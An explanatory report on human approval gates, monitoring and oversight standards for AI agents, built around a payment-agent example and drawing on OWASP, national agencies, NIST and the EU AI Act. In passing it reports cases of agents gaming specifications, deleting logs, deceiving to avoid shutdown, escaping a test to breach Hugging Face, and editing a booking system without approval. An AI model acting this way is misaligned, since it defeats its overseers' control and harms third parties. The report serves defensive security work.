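**accept ⇔ V(k, s, (a, r, c, n, t₀)) = 1 and n ∉ U and t₀ ≤ t ≤ t₀ + T**

*a* is the action the gate is about to release, in canonical form, *r* is the requester, *c* is the context and *t* is the current time. The approval contains the nonce *n*, the time of approval *t₀* and the signature *s*. The function *V* returns 1 if *s* is a valid signature over the five items in the inner brackets, using the key *k* of someone entitled to approve the action. *U* is the set of nonces already used, and *T* is the maximum lifetime of an approval. As soon as the gate accepts, it adds *n* to *U*.

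Suppose the manager approves the payment at 10:00 and *T* is 15 minutes. If the agent submits the same payment at 10:05, all three conditions hold and the gate releases it. If the amount has changed to 48,000 euros, *V* returns 0 because the manager never signed that data. If the agent submits the original payment again at 10:06, the gate rejects it because *n* is already in *U*. A first submission at 10:20 fails because the approval expired at 10:15.

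The gate must check *U* and add the nonce in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two copies of the request arriving at the same moment could both pass the check before the gate records either.

Display and rollback have no place in the formula, since one comes before the approval and the other after the action. They still matter to the result:

| Missing property | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Complete display | The manager approves a payment without seeing the detail that is wrong |
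| Binding to the action | The manager approves one payment and the agent makes a different one |
| Binding to the requester | Another agent or user takes advantage of the approval |
| Binding to the context | An approval from a test run releases a real payment |
| Single use | One approval pays the same invoice twice |
| Expiry | An old approval releases a payment after the facts have changed |
| Rollback | A failure partway through leaves the bank and the accounts in disagreement |

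Level 1 does not explicitly require any of these seven properties. A company that stops there needs a gate that verifies an approval, but a click recorded in a database might be enough.

### What a valid approval can't prove

A valid approval shows that someone used an authorised key to approve a particular payment, but not that they understood the request. Suppose a fraudster persuades an employee to change the supplier's account number in the company's records, then sends an invoice with the new number. The invoice matches the record, the screen displays the true parameters, and the manager approves. Every condition in the formula holds, but the money goes to the fraudster.

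Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, proposes a format for signed approvals and acknowledges this limit. The signature doesn't establish that the approver understood the action, that the action was legal or safe, or even who the approver was. It identifies a key, and a separate directory links that key to a named person. If the manager leaves a laptop unlocked, a colleague may be able to produce a valid approval.

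Better cryptography can't ensure that approvers understand a request, because that depends on what they know, how clear the screen is and how many requests arrive in a day. AISVS can require the screen to show complete parameters because a tester can compare the screen with the tool call. C9 has no test of whether managers notice a wrong account number, which would require managers as test subjects.

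### Testing one requirement

OWASP publishes a research wiki alongside AISVS that describes, for each requirement, the attacks the control addresses, the steps and tools an auditor can use, the evidence to collect and any known gaps. The requirement to bind approvals to the exact action is a good example, because a tester can try to break the binding.

The tester would connect the payment agent to a test bank and begin with an ordinary case. The agent requests a payment of 4,800 euros, the manager approves it, and the test bank should receive 4,800 euros. Without this run, a broken gate that refuses everything would pass the test.

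The tester then repeats the request several times, each time changing one thing between the approval and the payment. The tester changes the amount in one run and the account number in another. In other runs, a different agent sends the approved payment, or the tester moves the approval to a second copy of the test system. The gate should refuse every altered request. The tester should check for each refusal in the test bank's records as well as the gate's log, because the gate could log a refusal while the payment reached the bank by another route.

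Next the tester would find out where the software stores the signing key and whether the agent can reach it, because an agent with the key could sign its own approvals instead of altering the manager's. The evidence for this requirement would be the original and altered requests, the gate's log, the bank's records and the settings that control access to the key.

A pass means only that this version of the gate refused these alterations. To establish that every high-impact action goes through the gate, the tester needs a full list of the agent's tools and has to try each one that can change something outside the system. If a developer later adds a tool for issuing refunds, the earlier result doesn't cover it.

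Verifying 191 requirements takes far more work than answering a yes/no questionnaire. Beard suggests starting with the systems where failure would matter most, such as agents connected to privileged business processes, and building the requirements into code reviews and automated tests instead of checking them once a year. Many of the test runs on the payment gate would suit that approach, since software can repeat them after every change.

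### The Agent Control Standard

AISVS describes what an approval gate must do but not where to install it. Because agent platforms are built differently, a company that moves the payment agent to a new platform may have to rewrite its gate. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* addresses this by defining how platforms expose "middleware hooks" and how safety policies can act through them.

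A hook is a point where a program hands control to other software before it continues. An agent platform could offer one hook before the model receives an email, for example, and another before a tool call runs. The company would attach its payment policy to the second hook. The policies are declarative, meaning that they state the rule and the platform enforces it. A rule such as "every payment needs a verified approval" could then work on any platform that supports the standard.

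The ACS also aims to make it easier for a company to find out what an agent has access to, what it did and why. When OWASP announced the donation of the standard on September 2, 2026, Steve Wilson, who founded the Top 10 for LLM applications, said security teams should assume that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and should put enforceable controls around what it can access, decide and do. The head of WitnessAI, a security company that had just become a sponsor of the project, called the ACS an important step. This praise shows commercial interest in a shared standard but isn't evidence that the controls work.

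The ACS is at version 0.1, so its details may well change. Even a finished version would control only the actions that pass through a hook. If the payment agent can write and run code that can contact the bank directly, a policy attached to the payment tool does not apply to that code. The sandbox and the credential rules in C9 have to block that route. An assessor who finds that a platform supports the ACS still needs to check which policies the company has attached, and to which hooks.

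### Signed approval receipts

Approval systems usually record approvals in a database that the system's operator can edit. Schrock proposes a signed receipt that an outside auditor could check without trusting the operator. The approver keeps the private key, so the operator can pass requests along but can't forge a signature.

The receipt works much like the gate in AISVS. The software writes the action in canonical form and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the action changes. The approver signs this hash together with the agent's identity, a nonce, an expiry time, the version of the company's approval policy and the service meant to act on the approval. In Schrock's example, an agent proposes a $2.4 million transfer, two people must approve it, and the approvals expire after 15 minutes. The finished receipt also contains a record that the system has used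 the authorisation, and proof that the receipt appears in a log that reveals tampering.

Several rules go beyond the April draft of C9. Whoever proposes an action can't approve it. An approval given under one version of the company's policy doesn't count under another, which would matter if the company had just lowered its limit for single approvals. When an action needs two approvals, both must contain the same identifier for that attempt, so nobody can combine signatures from different attempts. The signing software must also build the approver's screen from the action itself and not from a separate description, which would help against the false summaries that ASI09 warns about.

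The agent may include its reason for asking a person, chosen from six categories such as irreversibility or uncertainty, with a statement of up to 280 characters. Because the approver signs this text too, an auditor can later see what reason the agent gave. Schrock calls it a claim, not proof of the agent's internal state. However, an attacker who controls the agent could use the statement to try to persuade the approver.

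Schrock considers the protection strongest when the service that carries out the action verifies the approval itself, and puts deployments that rely only on middleware in a weaker class. For the payment agent, that service would be the bank or the company's payment software, which could refuse an unapproved transfer even if the agent found a way around the ACS hook. The hook is middleware, so a company that checked approvals only there would fall into the weaker class.

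An auditor who checks a receipt offline can confirm that the signature is genuine and that the log contains the receipt. The auditor can't tell from the receipt alone whether the company has since withdrawn the approver's key, or whether an unconnected system accepted the same approval. The receipt doesn't prove that the payment took place either, so the auditor needs the bank's records to confirm that.

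AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and TII developed TRACE, an open standard for verifiable runtime evidence about the systems that run agents, and contributed it to the Linux Foundation (Kovacs, 2026, *Linux Foundation to Govern TRACE, an Open Standard for AI Runtime Attestation*). Such evidence serves a different purpose from a receipt. Schrock points out that proving a platform is trustworthy does not prove that a named person authorised an action.

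Schrock's proposal is an early-stage Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Schrock works for EMILIA Protocol, the company whose protocol the draft describes. Automated checks of mathematical models support the protocol's safety properties under stated assumptions, but they can't rule out mistakes in software that implements it.

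The text is also changing quickly. Schrock published revision 7 in July 2026 as an informational document. By August it had reached revision 11, which is intended for the IETF's standards track and expires on February 10, 2027 unless a newer revision replaces it. Revision 11 also corrects the example of a signed approval. In revision 10, the example left out a field, mentioned in the summary, for the service meant to act on the approval. A developer who copied that example would have produced approvals that didn't specify which service could use them.

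## The joint guidance of six national cyber security agencies

In May 2026, six government agencies from five countries published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with two US agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), and with the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is intended for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies.

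The guidance contains more than 100 recommended practices, grouped by whether a team is designing, developing, deploying or operating an agent. Unlike the requirements in AISVS, none has a number, a level or a test, so two assessors could disagree about whether a company follows a given practice. The agencies' strongest advice is in the introduction, where they tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A company that took this literally would not build the payment agent. Yet many of the other recommendations concern agents with dangerous powers.

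### Five groups of risk

| Risk group | What can go wrong | The agencies' example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs, or an attacker steals its identity | An attacker uses a procurement agent to change contracts and approve payments |
| Design and configuration | Weak choices made before launch leave gaps | A support agent relies on permission checks from start-up after an attacker takes over one of its components |
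| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, deceives people or obeys a malicious instruction | A patching agent deletes firewall logs |
| Structural | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | Agents accept each other's false outputs until the whole system fails |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace which component or decision caused an outcome | Several agents wrongly approve a payment, and their separate logs don't show why |

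Unlike OWASP's Top 10 for agents, the agencies' guidance treats accountability as a separate risk, because agents can start secondary tasks and delegate work in ways their operators don't see, and because agent logs are long and repetitive. Some tools also act outside the part of the system the company monitors. For the payment agent, such a gap could leave an auditor unable to tell whether anyone approved a transfer.

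### The procurement agent and the patching agent

In the agencies' privilege scenario, an organisation uses an agent to manage procurement approvals and correspondence with vendors. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. Other agents come to trust its outputs. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and so gains the agent's privileges. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert, because the logs attribute these actions to a trusted agent. The agencies call this a "confused deputy", a trusted program that someone with less authority manipulates into acting on their behalf.

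Readers can match the agencies' later recommendations to the scenarios, although the agencies don't do so themselves. Read-only access to the contract files would have prevented the changes to contracts. Least privilege alone would not have stopped the payments, because approving them was the agent's job. Stopping them would have required a person's approval before each payment, enforced by software that the compromised tool couldn't reach. The agencies also recommend just-in-time credentials, which a system issues only when an agent needs them. These would have shortened the time in which the attacker could misuse the agent's access, but a well-crafted request during a genuine task could still have succeeded.

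In the second scenario, an agent installs security patches and can write to any file on the company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch on every device and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both. The insider doesn't belong to the privileged IT group, but nothing checks for membership.

The most reliable remedy is the agencies' recommendation to isolate agents in enclaves with no write access to logs, because the deletion would then fail no matter who requested it. The agencies also advise holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it, which works if the reviewer asks why a patching job requires the deletion. Software that followed the AISVS rule to check the requester's permissions as well as the agent's would also have blocked the request. An input filter might well have missed it, because the request looks like routine maintenance.

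The agencies class this as a behaviour risk, although the agent did what its user asked. In Copty and colleagues' terms, it followed the user's intent but violated the organisation's. Better access controls would have prevented the harm without any change to the model.

### Controls from design to operation

At the design stage, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, listing it in a registry and refusing access to any unlisted agent. They also recommend separate agents for different functions. The company could split the payment agent into one agent that reads invoices and another that submits payments. An instruction hidden in an invoice would then reach only the first agent, which has no access to the bank. That agent could still pass on a false account number, so the company would need to check whatever passes between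 the two.

The agencies want testers to vary the tools, timing and degree of autonomy during development, and to sample several responses to the same prompt. Repeated sampling is needed because a payment agent that resists an injected instruction nine times out of ten will probably look safe in a single test. The agencies also want developers to restrict the agent to an approved list of tools and versions, and to prevent it from changing its own privileges.

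Deployment should be gradual. The payment agent might spend its first months drafting payments for a clerk to submit, then start submitting small ones itself. The agencies recommend explicit "do-not-do" rules, deny lists and constraints that the agent can't override, along with a second agent that checks new tasks against company policy. A central policy service should verify the agent's identity and permissions for every request. This addresses the fault in the support-agent scenario, where the system kept relying on permissions it had checked at start-up.

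Appendix A lists conventional security measures that an organisation should have in place before it introduces agents. They include credentials that expire when a job ends, integrity checks on messages, and regularly tested incident response plans. For the design stage, the agencies also suggest frameworks such as the Application Security Verification Standard, the older OWASP standard on which AISVS is modelled.

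One item in the appendix limits systems to components that the owner "fully understands", including their possible external effects. Elsewhere the agencies describe agents' decision-making as opaque and their behaviour as difficult to reproduce. A company can understand what its payment software does with a tool call, but nobody can predict every tool call a language model will make. A strict reading of the item would therefore rule out any agent built on a language model. The item makes more sense as a requirement that the owner know everything the agent can change.

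### Which actions need a person

The agencies say operators should prevent agents from taking high-impact actions without prior human approval. They call for approval checkpoints wherever an error would have serious consequences, such as in system resets, network egress (data leaving the network) and the deletion of critical records. Their examples don't include payments, whereas AISVS lists financial transfers. A company following the guidance would have to classify payments itself, using the agencies' criteria of potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. A bank transfer should easily qualify for a checkpoint on impact and reversibility.

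The agencies say that system designers or operators must decide when an action needs approval and must not delegate that decision to the agent. The guidance gives no reason alongside the rule, but its account of agent behaviour provides one. An agent may misread an ambiguous task, follow an injected instruction or bypass its system-level instructions to reach a goal, so it could also wrongly conclude that its next action needs no approval. If the payment agent's model could label a transfer as routine, an attacker would only have to influence that label to avoid the approval step. However, the rule doesn't protect a company whose designers set the approval threshold too high.

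The recommendations for designers go further and include "mandatory human approval for decision-making steps". Taken literally, this would require approval each time the payment agent matches an invoice to a purchase order, which could mean hundreds of requests a day in a busy finance department. In *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post from August 2026, Fisher and Galluzzo warn that relying too heavily on human approval creates a severe risk of "consent fatigue". They compare it to attacks in which a criminal sends login notifications until the victim accepts one without thinking. They argue by analogy and give no measurements of people supervising agents, but their argument is a good reason to prefer the narrower rule about high-impact actions.

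Fisher and Galluzzo mention approved "flight plans" for an agent's actions as one way to reduce the number of requests. Such a plan would suit predictable work better than invoices, because a plan that a manager approves in the morning can't contain the account number on an invoice that arrives at noon.

For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies accept approval from several agents instead of a person's. High-stakes actions need both agreement among agents and human approval. Agents that run on the same model or read the same falsified record may all make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

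Oversight also includes being able to monitor an agent live, interrupt its tasks, and audit and reverse its actions afterwards. An agent that meets an uncertain situation should stop and refer it to a person. The agencies want someone to be clearly responsible for errors, and they prioritise reviewing serious incidents in which a guardrail was triggered or a reviewer refused an action. For instance, if a manager refuses three payments to the same supplier in a week, someone should find out why the agent keeps proposing them. The agencies also recommend regularly testing whether an agent can get around its safeguards, including the human approval process.

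### Specification gaming and deception

The agencies' advice on specification gaming and deception comes close to describing an "alignment control", though they don't use that term. In specification gaming, an agent achieves its stated goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. In the agencies' example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require a restart. Similarly, a payment agent told to reduce overdue invoices could mark disputed invoices as settled. An approval gate on payments would not catch this, because no payment is made.

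The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend adversarial testing and reward modelling to detect specification gaming. In reward modelling, developers train a model to score an agent's behaviour and use the scores in the agent's training. The scores should reflect security constraints as well as performance, so an agent that skips an update to preserve uptime would lose marks. Only a company that trains or fine-tunes models can use reward modelling. A company that buys its model can still compare the agent's current objectives with an approved baseline before the agent acts, which the agencies also recommend.

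Deception is harder to control. The agencies say some AI systems have given false information or hidden their capabilities, and that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down. They recommend monitoring for differences between an agent's stated intentions and its actions, and using several independent systems to compare its reports with the logs. This comparison, like a display of the tools an agent has called, works for actions that leave a record. It reveals much less about why an agent chose one supplier's invoice over another's. The agencies also suggest using "interpretability tools" but don't name a particular method.

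A more basic weakness of testing is that agents may behave differently when they are being tested. The agencies recommend varying the timing and setting of tests, which makes a test harder to recognise but can't guarantee that the agent will behave the same way in use. They concede that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". Good test results therefore give a company limited grounds for removing an approval gate.

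### Low-risk tasks only

The agencies' advice to limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks already conflicted with practice when they published it. In the same introduction, they also say agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents* reports that most organisations give agents far more access than they can safely monitor, although the guidance contains no figures on this. By August, Fisher and Galluzzo described rapid deployment in areas from shopping to software development and enterprise security.

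Banking is a clear example of the conflict. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, has written a framework for examiners who assess banks' use of AI in payments, credit decisions and fraud detection. OCC (2026) includes controls for humans in and on the loop, and says that AI, including agents, can help banks serve customers faster and more consistently. The framework shows that one part of the US government is preparing to supervise uses that the advice from CISA and the NSA would exclude, although it doesn't show how many banks let agents make payments.

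Two incidents in the summer strengthened the case for caution. On July 24, 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate issued a notice about a test of OpenAI's models on a benchmark of hacking ability. To get the solution, the models exploited a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use. OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity, so the test is weak evidence of how often a deployed agent would do this. But it shows that a capable agent may try to get past technical barriers to reach its goal.

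The other incident involved an assistant that booked gym classes for its user. The Australian Signals Directorate discussed an ABC News report about it in a notice of August 11. The assistant changed the booking system without approval so that it could reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the change. The Directorate called this specification gaming and recommended human approval, particularly where an agent deals with third-party services or may affect other users.

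Most people would class booking a gym session as low-risk and non-sensitive, so the advice as worded would have permitted this agent. The harm came from what the agent could change, which its task description did not reveal. The agencies recommend classifying individual actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, which is a better guide. Under that approach, the agent could read the timetable without approval but would need approval to change another customer's place.

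The Directorate's later wording partly supports the argument that events have overtaken the advice. In its July notice, the Directorate tells organisations to begin with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy and privileges, and asks for human approval of "high-impact or sensitive actions". That request would be pointless if agents never handled anything sensitive. The joint guidance has the same tension, since its conclusion also refers to "beginning with" low-risk tasks. For individuals, however, the Directorate keeps the stricter rule in its August notice.

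Regulators and companies no longer treat the advice as a permanent limit on what organisations do with agents. It remains a sound starting point, because agents are being used in ways that current methods cannot yet prove safe. A company that goes ahead with the payment agent should take the agencies' advice as a reason to begin with drafts and small sums, and to require evidence before each increase in the agent's powers.

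### Extending existing frameworks with NIST's overlays

The agencies reason that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems, so they advise organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks. NIST's project on control overlays illustrates this approach, starting from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, enhancements and guidance derived by tailoring a standard baseline. To write one, NIST can select controls from the catalogue, modify them for particular risks, add advice for implementers and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open.

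An overlay could adapt two existing controls for the payment agent. The catalogue's least-privilege control, AC-6, already applies to an agent because it covers software processes acting for users as well as the users. The overlay could add that the agent may read supplier records but not edit them. AC-3(2) requires two authorised people to approve certain actions, which each organisation chooses. The overlay could list payments above a set sum among those actions and state that an agent can't be either approver.

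NIST has not yet published an overlay that does this. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a NIST project page updated on October 20, 2026, lists single-agent and multi-agent systems among five proposed use cases but has no draft for either. The page's only draft overlay text is an annotated outline from January for predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify.

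The overlays for agents will also come last. In January, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) set out a series of five reports, starting with an overview and ending with a joint report on single-agent and multi-agent systems. NIST had originally aimed to publish its first draft early in the 2026 fiscal year. It later planned to release drafts of the first two reports by the third quarter, which ended in June, but the October page has no mention of either. For now, a company that wants to apply SP 800-53 to an agent must tailor the controls itself, and two companies may do so very differently.

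NIST called the project COSAiS until October and now calls it COSIS, because a presidential order of September 29 replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new term doesn't imply a more capable system. Recent US documents define an "SI agent" much as NIST's earlier notice defined an AI agent.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) applies the same approach to incidents. Its ten voluntary practices, which the agencies link to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, cover incidents in which agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that break their operator's controls. One practice is to verify and strengthen containment before letting an agent resume work. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate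 highly capable agents, though the agencies say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy them.

NIST's wider programme, the AI Agent Standards Initiative, began in February 2026. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes three lines of work: voluntary guidelines to support industry standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research into agent identity and security evaluation. As part of the identity work, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards can apply to agents.

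Identity matters for human approval because many people give agents their own login details. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that an agent with a user's credentials can impersonate that user, which makes it hard to establish who did what. If the payment agent runs under the finance manager's account, the approval gate in the payment software may accept the agent's own click as the manager's approval. The company's log would then be complete, but it would record that the manager approved a payment the manager never saw.

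## Government requirements for human oversight: Australia, Singapore and the European Union

The six agencies' joint guidance is voluntary. Three other government texts give more detail on who should oversee an agent and what that person must be able to do. Australia's text applies to its own government agencies. Singapore's is voluntary guidance for any organisation that deploys agents. The European Union's AI Act is law, but its duties on human oversight won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

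| Text | Who it is for | Force | What would show compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's agentic AI addendum | Australian Government agencies | "Must" and "should" criteria | Records of who is accountable and how people oversee the agent, with no set test |
| Singapore's framework | Any organisation deploying agents | Recommendations | Nothing formal, though IMDA suggests indicators to track |
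| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Companies that supply or use high-risk AI systems | Legal duties | The supplier's conformity assessment and the user's records; the technical standard is still a draft |

### Australia's "must" and "should" criteria

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) advises the Australian Government on digital strategy and standards. In June 2026 it published an addendum on agents to its AI technical standard, and agencies that use agents should apply both. DTA (2026) says agents will remain under the "continuous supervision of authorised human personnel", who can watch them in real time, adjust their actions and stop them.

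The addendum consists of numbered criteria, which fall under either "Agencies must" or "Agencies should". In the introduction, however, the Australian Government calls the addendum best-practice guidance, so it isn't obvious how binding a "must" is. The most natural reading is that an agency can't claim to follow the addendum if it skips a "must" criterion, but can skip a "should" criterion for a good reason. These are the criteria that matter most for guardrails and oversight:

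| Criterion | Subject | Force |
|---|---|---|
| AGT.1.1 | Human accountability for the agent's decisions | Must |
| AGT.1.2 | Oversight in or on the loop | Must |
| AGT.1.3 | Explanations of the agent's decisions | Must |
| AGT.3.3 | Access limits, guardrails and other constraints | Must |
| AGT.3.4 | Fail-safes and kill switches | Must |
| AGT.3.5 | Choice of tools, including approvals for high-impact tools | Should |
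| AGT.3.6 | Decision points, including safeguards against bypassing approvals | Should |

Under the Australian Government's AGT.1.1, an agent can be responsible for a task, but a person is accountable for the result, even if the agent made its decisions alone over many steps. If a department used the payment agent, it might make its head of accounts accountable for every transfer. It would also need records that trace each outcome back to the agent's actions. Making one person accountable gives them a strong reason to ask how the agent works before it goes live, though it doesn't stop a wrong payment.

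AGT.1.2 requires an agency to keep a human in or on the loop. Its listed practices include real-time monitoring, human review at key stages, documented escalation routes and a way for people to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions. The ability to intervene is a weaker control than prior approval, because a payment may go through before anyone watching reacts.

The addendum mentions approvals for high-impact tools only in AGT.3.5, a "should" criterion. A department could therefore argue that it meets every "must" in the table without an approval gate on payments. An assessor could reply that AGT.1.2 calls for "effective" oversight, and that watching irreversible transfers go through isn't effective. I expect most careful departments to adopt the gate anyway. OWASP's verification standard requires such a gate even at its lowest level.

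AGT.3.6 also recommends that agencies build their safeguards into the decision logic so that an agent can't finish a task by bypassing an approval.

Under AGT.3.3, agencies are to place guardrails on inputs, tools and outputs. The Australian Government describes the purpose of guardrails as detecting and minimising the risks of harmful content, which is close to the narrow sense of "guardrail". An invoice with the wrong account number contains nothing harmful in that sense, so the useful protection for the payment agent comes from other parts of the criterion, under which each agent has its own identity, reaches only the information and tools it needs, can't give itself more access and operates within mapped constraints. The criterion also suggests software that forces the model's output into a fixed structure, but this has the same limits as the format checks in OWASP's verification standard.

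For cases where these limits fail, AGT.3.4 requires agencies to design fail-safes such as automatic rollback and to set minimum technical requirements for kill switches. The addendum does not specify how fast a kill switch must work, so two agencies could set very different requirements and both comply.

The addendum suggests recording the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering, as evidence for AGT.1.3. IMDA warns that this text may not faithfully explain what the agent did. An auditor should therefore give more weight to the log of tool calls.

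### How Singapore bounds an agent's risks in advance

Singapore's minister for digital development launched the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* on January 22, 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as guidance that recommends technical and non-technical measures. After feedback from more than 60 companies, IMDA published version 1.5 in May with several new case studies.

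IMDA wants organisations to decide whether a task suits an agent before they consider how to supervise it. They should estimate how bad a failure would be and how likely it is. The damage depends on how much error the business can tolerate, what data and outside systems the agent can reach, whether it can change things or only read them, and whether anyone can undo the changes. The likelihood rises with the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and the system, exposure to untrusted material, and reliance on a supplier whose product the organisation can't inspect.

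The payment agent could do serious damage because it moves money and transfers are hard to reverse. The company can't change that, but it can make failure less likely by giving the agent a fixed procedure to follow. IMDA recommends such procedures, along with minimal access to tools and a way to take a faulty agent offline. An organisation that relies on a less dependable limit, such as an instruction in a prompt, should add monitoring or human review.

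Dayos, a business software company, applied this kind of assessment to an agent that handles its internal IT requests. It scored each type of request on how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve them with the user, without an engineer |
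| 30% | Failed connections between systems, account-code updates | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Production releases, security changes | Nothing |

A reviewer audits a sample of the automated requests every two weeks. The scheme is a good example of setting limits by action, but Dayos overstates the case by calling the first group "fully reversible". If the agent wrongly grants someone access to a folder, an engineer can withdraw the access later but can't recover files the person has already copied. The audit would find the mistake too late. Access requests would fit better in the second group, at least for sensitive folders.

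### Approval checkpoints and inattentive approvers

IMDA suggests four kinds of checkpoint at which an agent should wait for a person:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare
- irreversible actions, such as payments
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- actions that the user has chosen to approve, such as purchases above a certain sum

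The checkpoint for unusual behaviour covers cases that a fixed list of actions can miss. A company that lets the payment agent pay small invoices on its own could still require approval when an invoice is twice the supplier's usual amount, or when the agent opens a database it has never used before.

The approval request should be short and make the risk clear. IMDA advises against showing the approver long logs or raw data, but OWASP's verification standard requires the screen to show every parameter in full. A payment screen can do both by showing a one-line warning above the amount and account number, but this is harder with a long shell command, a line of text that tells a computer what to do.

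Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, explains such commands in plain language, including any side effects. It can read files without approval but needs permission to edit them, and that permission lasts for one session. Approval of a shell command can be permanent for a project. This reduces the number of requests, but one click then covers commands the engineer hasn't seen yet. CodeBuddy partly compensates by asking again when a command looks suspicious, even if the engineer has already approved that type. How well this works depends on how reliably the software recognises suspicious commands.

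Much of IMDA's advice on oversight concerns approvers who stop paying attention. IMDA attributes this to alert fatigue, which comes from too many requests, and automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially one that has worked well in the past. Approvers can therefore become less careful as an agent improves. IMDA recommends training approvers to recognise common failures, checking that they have the expertise to judge the agent's work, and asking for a written justification when the risk is high.

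It also recommends auditing the approvers. An organisation can track how often they reject or change an action, how long they take, and whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. A low rejection rate or a very short response time may mean that someone is approving requests without reading them.

A low rejection rate doesn't show whether a manager is catching errors unless the company knows how many payments were wrong. Suppose the payment agent proposes 1,000 payments in a month and five are wrong. A manager who catches all five has a rejection rate of 0.5%, and one who catches only one has a rate of 0.1%. The company could learn more by inserting test invoices with known errors, blocking their payments from reaching the bank, and counting how many each manager rejects.

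### Which agents the EU treats as high-risk

The human oversight duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. The Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose, so an agent is not high-risk merely because it is an agent. The high-risk category covers uses listed in Annex III, which according to the National Law Review include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. It also covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. Article 6 exempts some Annex III systems that pose little risk.

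An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk. X0PA, one of the companies in IMDA's case studies, sells recruitment agents of this kind and keeps people in charge of shortlisting and final selection. The payment agent probably isn't high-risk, even though it could lose a great deal of money, because paying suppliers' invoices is not among these uses.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. It narrows the product route by counting a component as a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. This excludes components that serve solely for convenience, automation or efficiency. The amendment also mentions "Agentic AI", but only in a list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems. The code describes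 a type of technology and doesn't make all agents high-risk.

The amendment also postponed the start of the duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The main reasons the EU's legislators gave were the late arrival of technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

Systems already on the market before the relevant date are also exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. This exemption could matter a lot for agents, because companies often update them. Replacing the underlying model might well be a significant change, correcting a typing error in the prompt would not be, and adding a new tool falls somewhere between. *Security and Privacy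 in Agentic AI* (2026) lists the effect of updates and new tools on oversight duties as an open research question.

### The five abilities in Article 14

The EU AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or puts its name on it, from the deployer, which uses it. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online copy of the current text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

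The provider must supply the system so that the overseer has five abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table illustrates them with a recruitment agent.

| Ability | What the overseer can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | Know the system's capacities and limits, monitor it and notice anomalies | A recruiter knows that the agent often misjudges unusual career paths |
| Resist automation bias | Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output | The recruiter knows that a high score makes it tempting to skip the CV |
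| Interpret | Read the output correctly | The recruiter knows what a matching score of 82 measures |
| Override | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The recruiter restores an applicant whom the agent rejected |
| Stop | Intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state | The recruiter stops a batch of rejection emails and can see who has already received one |

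A tester can check the last two on a running system, as with an approval gate. For example, the tester can press the stop button during a batch and see what happens to the remaining emails. The other three depend on what a person knows and notices, so a demonstration of the software can't show whether they are met.

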